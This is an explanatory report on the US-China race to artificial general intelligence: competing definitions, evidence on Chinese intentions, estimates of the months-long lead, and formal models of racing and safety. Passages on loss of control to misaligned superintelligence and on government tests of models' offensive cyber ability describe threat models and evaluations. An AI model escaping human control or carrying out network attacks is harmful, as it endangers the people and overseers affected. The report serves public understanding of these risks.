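# Factors that could speed up a race between the United States and China to artificial general intelligence

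## What is the race to AGI, and what would speed it up?

The race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a competition to build the first AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Most of the strongest developers are in the United States and China, and many politicians, executives and analysts describe the two countries as the contestants. Companies do most of the building, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. The two governments influence these companies through funding, regulation, military contracts and trade restrictions.

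### The basic terms

There is no single test for AGI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when it will arrive to differences in definition. One definition, common in surveys of experts, requires systems that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures progress with adapted psychological tests in ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. On that scale OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory a particular weakness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) sets a higher bar, requiring AGI to perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. An AI system could match the typical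 worker well before it matched the best one, so well-informed people could disagree about whether anyone had built AGI yet, and a few already maintain that someone has.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. It could follow AGI quickly, because AI systems that can do AI research would help build better systems, which would do the research better still. Researchers call this cycle an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas require procurement and production before they change an economy. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Donald Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 directing the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. An American official who speaks of super intelligence may therefore mean AI of any kind.

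A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train and run it with compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialised chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) counts data centres and electricity as part of compute and divides its use between serving customers, making models stronger and making them safer. These uses share the same chips, so a company that gives more compute to one has less for the others. Training produces the model weights, the numbers a model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without repeating the training. A lead is the number of months a follower needs to match what the leader can do now.

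### What makes it a race

A rivalry becomes a race when it has a finish line, at least two parties are trying to reach it first, and the winner gets a prize that the runner-up does not. For AGI, each of these conditions is open to doubt.

The race has no clear finish line, partly because definitions of AGI differ. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also raises the possibility that AGI will not arrive at a single moment or in a way that outsiders can observe. In that case, neither government would know that the race was over or have an obvious point at which to stop.

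American officials have said their country is in a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, referring to the crash programme that built the first atomic bombs. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. Whether China is also racing is disputed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the objection that a race needs "at least two competitors trying to win". On that view, the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies.

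The supposed prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The argument is that the first country to reach AGI would use it for AI research, pull further ahead, and reach superintelligence while its rival was still catching up. It would then turn superintelligence into military power that the rival could not counter, for example by locating the rival's missile submarines or building a missile defence that stops every incoming missile, either of which would undermine the rival's nuclear deterrent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this view in order to oppose it.

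Critics dispute the last step, from having AGI to gaining wealth and power. A state would still have to convert one into the other, as CNAS points out, and the conversion might fail or cost more than other ways of reaching the same end. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argues that a nuclear power could frustrate even an AGI-assisted first strike with decoys, random movement and alternative delivery systems, and that the attacker could never test such a strike in advance. These are good reasons to doubt the benefits of winning, but they do less to prevent a race, because governments act on what they expect. Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that a disarming strike may be technically unrealistic, but the fear that a rival is close to one could still provoke an attack.

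In July 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones. President Trump issued the AI Action Plan that July, with nearly a hundred federal actions according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). In November he launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Trump and China's President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. In September they met in Washington and agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 29 September six American companies signed the White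 House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact on safety controls. The US Commerce Department tightened chip limits again on 16 November. Three days later the two presidents met in Shenzhen, for the third time that year, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed there that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

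### Two meanings of "speeding up"

Speeding up a race can mean that AGI arrives sooner or that the parties give up more caution for speed. If a developer finds a more efficient training method that saves three months, and keeps all its safety tests, AGI arrives sooner with no loss of caution. If a chip shortage instead delays the developer by three months, and it makes up the time by dropping three months of tests, AGI arrives on the same date as before but with less caution.

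Many formal models assume that developers gain speed by neglecting safety. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who follow safety procedures bear a cost and advance at a speed of 1, while those who ignore the procedures avoid that cost and advance faster than 1. A developer's risk of a setback rises with the share of steps on which it ignores the procedures. Such a model cannot represent a discovery that makes everyone faster without reducing safety.

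Gan separates the two by holding safety effort fixed and letting companies choose only how much compute to put into making models stronger. The danger at any moment follows the formula

danger = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the best model, F′ is the rate at which capability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) stands for the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and k(F) for the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Slowing down has a cost here, because people spend more months exposed to each level of capability. It also has a benefit, because they reach each level with more safety knowledge. In Gan's baseline a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. If safety research taught nothing, that benefit would vanish and delay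 would only add exposure.

With these assumptions, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they instead follow a common research rule chosen for their joint benefit, the period lengthens to 69 months and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. Requiring the racing companies to raise the share of compute they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, without otherwise slowing them, lowers the probability only to about 54%. The 75% is an input taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The White House Accord provides for safety controls and audits but lets companies develop AI as fast as they like. In the model, an agreement of that kind can reduce risk without slowing the race.

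### Three routes to a faster race

A factor can speed up the race by changing what a side can do, what it gains by being first, or what it believes about its rival. More chips or better methods increase what a side can do, and their most direct effect is on when AGI arrives. A larger prize, such as the prospect of military dominance, gives a side more to lose from each month of delay, and so more reason to spend money and drop precautions. Beliefs alone can have the same effect, since a government that thinks its rival is about to win may hurry even if the rival is years away.

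A single measure can affect the pace of the race in several ways at once, some speeding it up and others slowing it down. Limits on chip exports make Chinese developers less capable, but they may also convince Beijing that Washington means to win a race, which would give China a reason to try to develop AGI faster. The net effect depends on which of these effects is stronger, and judging that requires evidence about each factor.

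Some experimental evidence suggests that a rival's conduct matters more than the size of the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

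The two researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. A player's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's last move: players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though in the fullest analyses this effect was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for each player's opening move. The researchers found both patterns through exploratory analysis after their registered predictions had failed, and volunteers in a game are very different from governments. The players could also see each other's moves, while Washington and Beijing mostly have to guess what the other is doing.

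### Why the pace matters

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to fear a race: a rival could overtake the United States, the race could trigger a war, and people could lose control of their future to far more intelligent agents. They draw on existing research in international relations and AI, and offer no new data.

At most one side can win the race, and it might not be the United States. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, so they see a further risk that an American sprint might prompt China to start.

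War could start in several ways. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a nuclear power that thought it was falling behind might let machines decide whether to launch its weapons. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win. A state that feared a sudden and permanent loss of power might also strike first. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about this last possibility because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and because attacking the data centres of a nuclear-armed country is a desperate act. They think a first strike would be more likely if one side could see the other's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion.

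A slower race is not necessarily safer. In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which each state is unsure what the other can do, and that a faster and more transparent race would shorten this period. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, in effect replies that speed is the danger, because rivals who hurry cut corners on safety and security. The disagreement depends largely on whether a fast race could be transparent. Competitors usually have reasons to hide their progress, and Rendall and colleagues expect racing to increase secrecy, so the transparency Kreps wants would be hard to achieve.

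Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control potentially the worst risk. Developers do not yet know how to make sure that a very capable AI pursues the goals they meant to give it, a difficulty known as the alignment problem. A race would leave less time to solve it, draw money and people away from safety research, and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work on it together. Both kinds of speed, reaching AGI sooner and developing it less carefully, would leave more of the problem unsolved. Aschenbrenner argued instead that the United States should race to gain a healthy lead, because it could then use some of those months to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues answer that this works only if the leading country wants to use its lead that way, and they see little concern for alignment in the Trump administration.

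## Is China trying to reach AGI first?

China's government wants the country to lead the world in AI, but it has published no plan to reach AGI first. Some heads of Chinese companies say that AGI is their goal, though they have far less money to spend on it than their American rivals. The government and the companies need to be considered separately, because what one says about its aims is weak evidence of what the other intends or is building.

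### What the government has asked for

In 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan that set the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. The plan described AI as a strategic technology over which countries compete. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025), a Politburo session under Xi Jinping put the plan into operation in 2018 and defined breakthroughs at the frontier of AI as a lever of national power.

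Whether the 2017 plan also made AGI a goal depends on translation. The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system useful for many tasks without being as capable as a person. Readers of *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the phrase has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. They disagreed about which meaning the planners intended, and one concluded that it depends on context. An English headline about China's "AGI plan" may therefore overstate what the Chinese text says.

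The AI Plus initiative is mainly about adoption. The State Council's document of August 2025 covers six broad areas, including science, industry and public services, and sets a target of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Specialists disagree about whether the initiative concerns AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article on the origins of the race story, reports that the text never refers to AGI or superintelligence. The Jamestown Foundation maintains that the initiative wrote "AGI-linked targets" into the country's benchmarks for modernisation. Both could be right if "AGI-linked" covers any target that more general AI would help to meet. But a country could reach 90% penetration with models that fall well short of AGI, so the targets are poor evidence of an attempt to build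 it.

In the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the National People's Congress adopted in March 2026, the government undertakes to encourage work on several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". This English translation is from WKO, the Austrian chamber of commerce. The Chinese sentence, which *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* reproduces, contains no word for "actively". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The consultancy reads "explore" as a hedge, because Beijing may doubt that making today's models larger is the only way to more general AI and may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

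The rest of the plan supports that reading. The planners set targets of 500,000 new base stations for advanced 5G networks and about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power, but the clause on general AI has no date, budget or measure of success. The government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for that year, does not mention AGI. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the plan, the writer Johanna Costigan infers that officials regard AGI as a worthwhile long-term pursuit but not an urgent one.

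Martin Chorzempa, an economist, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan and six in the previous one. Most of the plan's AI programme is about using AI. One chapter covers the supply of computing power, models and data, and the next covers the spread of AI through industry, education, health care, elderly care and government. Even in the section on models, the planners expect valuable applications to drive improvements in the models. The frontier work they list includes better AI chips, new model designs and research on how models reach decisions. They also want a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", but list it under brain science, next to research on brain diseases.

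The plan's most urgent language is about technological self-reliance. The government promises "unconventional measures" for breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and other technologies for which China depends on foreigners. An article in the Communist Party's *Study Times*, published alongside the plan, explained such measures with American examples, including the Genesis Mission and the law that subsidises chip factories. Advanced chips would help a Chinese developer build AGI, but China has other reasons to want them, since they also go into phones, cars and weapons. The plan also gives priority to "intelligentised" (AI-enabled) warfare, according to Janes, a defence publisher.

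Chinese leaders treat AI as a major technology. In January 2026 Xi called it an "epoch-making technological transformation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). China's main economic planning body has compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. These comparisons suggest that they expect AI to make a country richer and stronger as it spreads. None of these statements endorses the American argument that whoever reaches AGI first would suddenly gain a decisive strategic advantage.

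### What Chinese companies say and spend

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI, and Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, has the same ambition. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI the company's primary objective. In September 2025 he went further, giving a speech in Hangzhou in front of a screen that read "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence." NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* described the speech as a sign of a shift in China's approach. Alibaba's share price rose strongly afterwards, so talk of superintelligence can also be a way to please investors.

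Other Chinese companies are less committed to AGI or expect it later. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has predicted that AGI will not arrive before 2034. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has moved AI quickly into products. It launched a phone with the manufacturer ZTE, and the phone's assistant can operate other apps by itself. This is evidence of commercial ambition, and it would make sense whether or not ByteDance expected AGI soon.

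An American goal can reach a Chinese company through the people it hires. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, and said at a Tencent event in Beijing that "in China we should establish a long-term AGI organization". CNBC (2026) reports that local authorities helped organise the event and that a senior Beijing official gave the opening remarks. The official's presence shows that a company can discuss AGI openly in front of the government, but not that the government has adopted the goal. *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), from High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese technology, likewise distinguishes technology leaders, who talk freely about AGI, from policymakers, who do not seem focused on a race to it.

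These companies have much less money available than their American competitors. Zhipu AI, whose leaders also say they are pursuing AGI, raised about $2 billion through funding rounds and its stock market listing, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. The largest Chinese companies, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, can afford more than Zhipu because they can fund AI from the profits of their other businesses. They would still struggle to match Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026.

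State money does not close the gap. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* mentions a commitment of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) to AI and robotics, announced by the state-owned Bank of China. Even if the bank gave all of it to frontier model developers, it would equal about a fifth of what the four American companies planned to spend in a single year.

Low spending is ambiguous evidence of how much a company wants AGI, because the company may lack interest or may be unable to raise the money or buy the chips.

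### Races other than AGI

In *China is running multiple AI races*, a 2026 Brookings commentary, the researcher Kyle Chan argues that most Chinese developers are competing over efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. In his account, Liang and Wu are exceptions because most of the industry talks much less about AGI as a turning point in history.

The race for efficiency is about getting more out of scarce chips. One method, mixture of experts, divides a model into parts and activates only the few each input needs. Another, sparse attention, has the model compare each word with a selection of earlier words instead of all of them. A third, quantisation, stores the model's numbers with less precision. Alibaba used quantisation to halve the memory that some of its models need, and Moonshot applied it during training as well. DeepSeek's V3.2, which uses sparse attention, came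 close to OpenAI's GPT-5 on difficult reasoning tasks, probably with far less compute. Some of this performance may come from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, but Chan considers that only a partial explanation.

In the race for adoption, Chinese companies release models whose weights anyone can download, then sell services around them. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service. The physical race includes robotaxis, delivery drones and humanoid robots, and China benefits from factories that can make this hardware cheaply and in large numbers.

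Chan attributes these priorities to American export controls and smaller budgets, which make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to compete on compute, and to government policy that rewards companies for putting AI to use. In a later podcast, Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Chan described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously but do not organise their strategy around AGI.

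This is persuasive about what Chinese developers are trying to do, but less so about how fast China will approach AGI. A method that lets a company train a strong model with fewer chips also helps it train a stronger one with the chips it has, and sales of services can pay for research. A developer that competed only on efficiency could therefore end up close to the American frontier, and V3.2 is an example. Researchers also disagree about whether larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao think true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. On that view, building robots is a way of pursuing AGI.

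Beijing's policy on foreign chips suggests that reaching AGI first is not its top priority. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, the Chinese government limited imports of it to protect the market for Chinese chips. In doing so, it accepted slower AI progress in the short term in return for less dependence on the United States.

### Did the race story begin in the West?

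Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a race between the two countries began as a fiction. His paper is the source of the objection that a race needs two competitors trying to win. It disputes a strong version of the story, in which China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world permanently. Rendall and colleagues quote its conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that many of these actors stand to gain from the story through investment and looser regulation. He does not rule out that a leader in AI could one day make its advantage permanent.

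Much of the history comes from a Transformer article whose author has also written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would give China the lead. In its proposals for the 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to justify every request, including weaker copyright limits on training data.

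This history gives good reason to distrust companies that invoke China while asking for money or lighter regulation. It doesn't settle what China is doing, because a self-interested claim may still be true. Transformer itself traces the American fear of losing an AI race to a real Chinese document, the State Council's 2017 plan, which openly announced an ambition to lead. The companies added the claim that China was aiming at AGI and the permanent dominance that might follow.

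In The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, write that most of the influential advisers to the Chinese government doubt that AGI is imminent and see current methods as promising but probably not enough. It is unclear whether China's top leaders even want AGI as Americans define it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-style project. Their article appeared on 14 September, shortly before Wu's speech on superintelligence and six months before the five-year plan. Wu's speech weakens any claim that Chinese companies are uninterested in AGI, but the plan's single clause does much less to weaken their argument about the state.

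### The case that China is racing

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the competition between the two countries, argues that the Communist Party is "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories pursuing frontier AI. Anthropic holds that these laboratories trail because they lack compute, and that they have stayed close by evading export controls and distilling American models. On this account, China emphasizes efficiency and applications more because it is short of chips than because it lacks interest in the frontier.

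Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But people without that interest, including Chan, support its claim about compute, and executives at leading Chinese laboratories have said that they cannot get enough chips. Anthropic's claim about motive is narrower than it first appears, because it does not assert that Beijing has a programme to build AGI first. Anthropic also cautions that "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, and describes a continuing contest in which the capability of models matters most, followed by how widely each country uses and exports them.

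The Jamestown Foundation makes the most direct case that the state wants AGI. It argues that the central government treats frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI through the economy as mutually reinforcing parts of one strategy. Breakthroughs would give the Party control over general AI, while widespread use would bring commercial returns and political support. The city of Beijing and several provinces have also had AGI initiatives since 2020. Local initiatives are weaker evidence than national ones, because Chinese local governments often compete to attract a fashionable industry. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in DigiChina that many of them built data centres without regard to demand, and that the new five-year plan tries to restrain them.

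Other specialists reject the idea of a single race to AGI but still see Beijing as highly competitive. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, told Brookings that the word "race" oversimplifies both countries' aims, but that racing is "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States. He said American politicians often invoke a race to justify policies they already favour. Chorzempa finds the same drive in the five-year plan, which refers to "fierce international competition" and to seizing the strategic initiative. Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

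This evidence shows that the Chinese state wants to lead in AI and that some Chinese companies want to build AGI. The state's plans contain no direct evidence that it has decided to reach AGI before the United States, and the specialists who take Beijing's ambitions most seriously have produced none. China could start such an effort quickly if its leaders became convinced that AGI was near and would bring lasting power, because it already has companies, researchers and an industrial policy to build on.

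### What a change of course would look like

A government that decided to race would probably begin with compute, because China has too few advanced chips to supply every developer well. It could take chips from cloud companies and local data centres and give them to one or two laboratories. The five-year plan provides for a national computing network, but Schaefer explains that the network is meant to send work to data centres with spare capacity, so that existing chips do not sit idle. This spreads compute among many users instead of concentrating it as a race would. The planners also promise feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, but building one for a single frontier developer would be a much stronger sign that China was racing.

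A state-run AGI project would be an even clearer sign that China is trying to reach AGI first, especially if it had its own budget and took senior researchers from private companies. So would a national target with a date, or an end to the limits on imported chips. Smaller changes in official language would also matter. The 2026 work report does not mention AGI, so including it among the priorities for 2027 would suggest that leaders had begun to see it as a near-term task.

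Greater secrecy would be harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves, although DW reported that Xi was still encouraging open-source development that summer. After Xi's speech at the World AI Conference, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* noted reports that China might restrict access to its open models, and could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or about losing know-how. A government might restrict access before a sprint to AGI, but it might equally do so to protect an industry or gain leverage in trade talks.

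By early December 2026, there was no public sign that Beijing had concentrated the country's compute on a frontier developer or set up a national AGI project. In October, Rendall and colleagues still saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. But they base their doubt that China is racing on its public statements and actions, and a government could keep the early stages of a project secret. A large project would be harder to hide because it would need many advanced chips and well-known researchers, and other Chinese companies would notice when both became scarce.

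## How far apart are the two countries, and why might a small lead matter?

In late 2026 most published estimates placed the best Chinese AI models three to nine months behind the best American ones. Theories of races suggest that competitors take the greatest risks when they are nearly tied, so a lead this short could be dangerous. The lead could also become far more valuable if AI systems took over the work of improving AI.

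### Estimates of the lead

The shortest of these estimates is about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, with publicly available closed models, which users can reach only through their developers' services. Raschka counted the days since a closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on an index that rates models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 had since reached 368.

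Comparing open-weight with closed models is relevant to the gap between the two countries only because the strongest open-weight model is Chinese and the strongest closed models are American. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the strongest closed models, which put China about three months ahead in open-weight models.

In cybersecurity the gap seems to be wider. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to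 ten months through most of 2025. In December AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had launched in October, on three simulated computer networks. The model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

The US government tests Chinese models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind the American frontier. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar in cybersecurity ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old.

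In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, but did not estimate the gap with American models in months. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In a separate set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious kind of break-in. The best American models did so in 20 tasks on average.

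In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, the writer Dan Wang compares laboratories instead of single models and estimates that American ones lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. Wang once thought China was better placed to win in the long run, but has become more doubtful as the gap in computing power has grown. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

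### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's published results, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months because it added tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some with private questions. On a public set of software problems, V4 Pro solved 74% and Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On a private CAISI test that involves rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

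Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, or tune a model for the type of problem they expect. Some public tests have also become too easy to separate the models. On the three mathematics competitions that CAISI used, V4 Pro and every American model in the comparison scored at least 90%. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models trailing by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones.

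The lag also depends on the skill. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average on Epoch AI's general index, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. Even within cybersecurity, AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on 70 narrow tasks but further behind on long attacks with many steps (Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026). When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, the model beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at designing web pages and apps. That launch led to the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later the British and American institutes published much less favorable cybersecurity results.

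The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it is short just after a Chinese release and grows until the next one. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, Raschka's method put the model 64 days behind. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days only because 29 days had passed. The lag was 52 days if measured on 23 October, when Moonshot first offered the model as a paid service. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than the model on another widely used index that day.

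One way to avoid this problem is to fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers this method but admits that the answer depends on the type of line and that a trend line can hide a sudden jump. CAISI also draws trend lines. It scores models by estimating each model's ability and each test question's difficulty together. On this scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

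*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. This percentage cannot be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising, and a small difference near the top of a test can take a long time to close.

Most of these estimates measure how old an American model was when a Chinese model matched it. The current lead is the time China will need to match what American models can do today. The two are equal only if Chinese developers keep up their current pace.

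Private tests and long tasks are probably the better guide for a race to AGI, because an AI that can do most intellectual work must solve unfamiliar problems and work on a task for a long time. They suggest a lag closer to six or eight months than to three. But CAISI ran its tests before Kimi K3.1 Pro existed, and AISI's December result, for two models launched about four months apart, suggests the lag may now be somewhat shorter.

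### What unreleased models do to the figures

Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and outsiders usually cannot tell how much earlier. The public gap is still accurate if both sides wait equally long before releasing their models. But if American developers hold their best models back for five months and Chinese developers for two, a public American lead of three months is really a lead of six. If the delays are reversed, the two countries are level.

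It is hard to say whether this error makes the American lead look larger or smaller than it is. Anthropic reported that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves, which would mean that public figures exaggerate the lead. But American companies also have reasons to delay releases, such as safety testing or the cost of serving a very large model. The private models may matter most for the race, since a developer can use its best model to help build the next one without selling it.

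### A model of a close race

A small lead can make a race more dangerous even if nobody wants a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of how this happens. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does not, everyone suffers a disaster.

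Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds the rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that both know each other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Winning in this way is worth slightly less than s − D to the follower, because that is the chance that its own AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

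s × (1 − e) ≥ s − D

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader can therefore take precautions up to that point, but any more would tempt the follower to cut corners and win. This gives the paper's formula:

leader's safety = D/e, up to a maximum of 1

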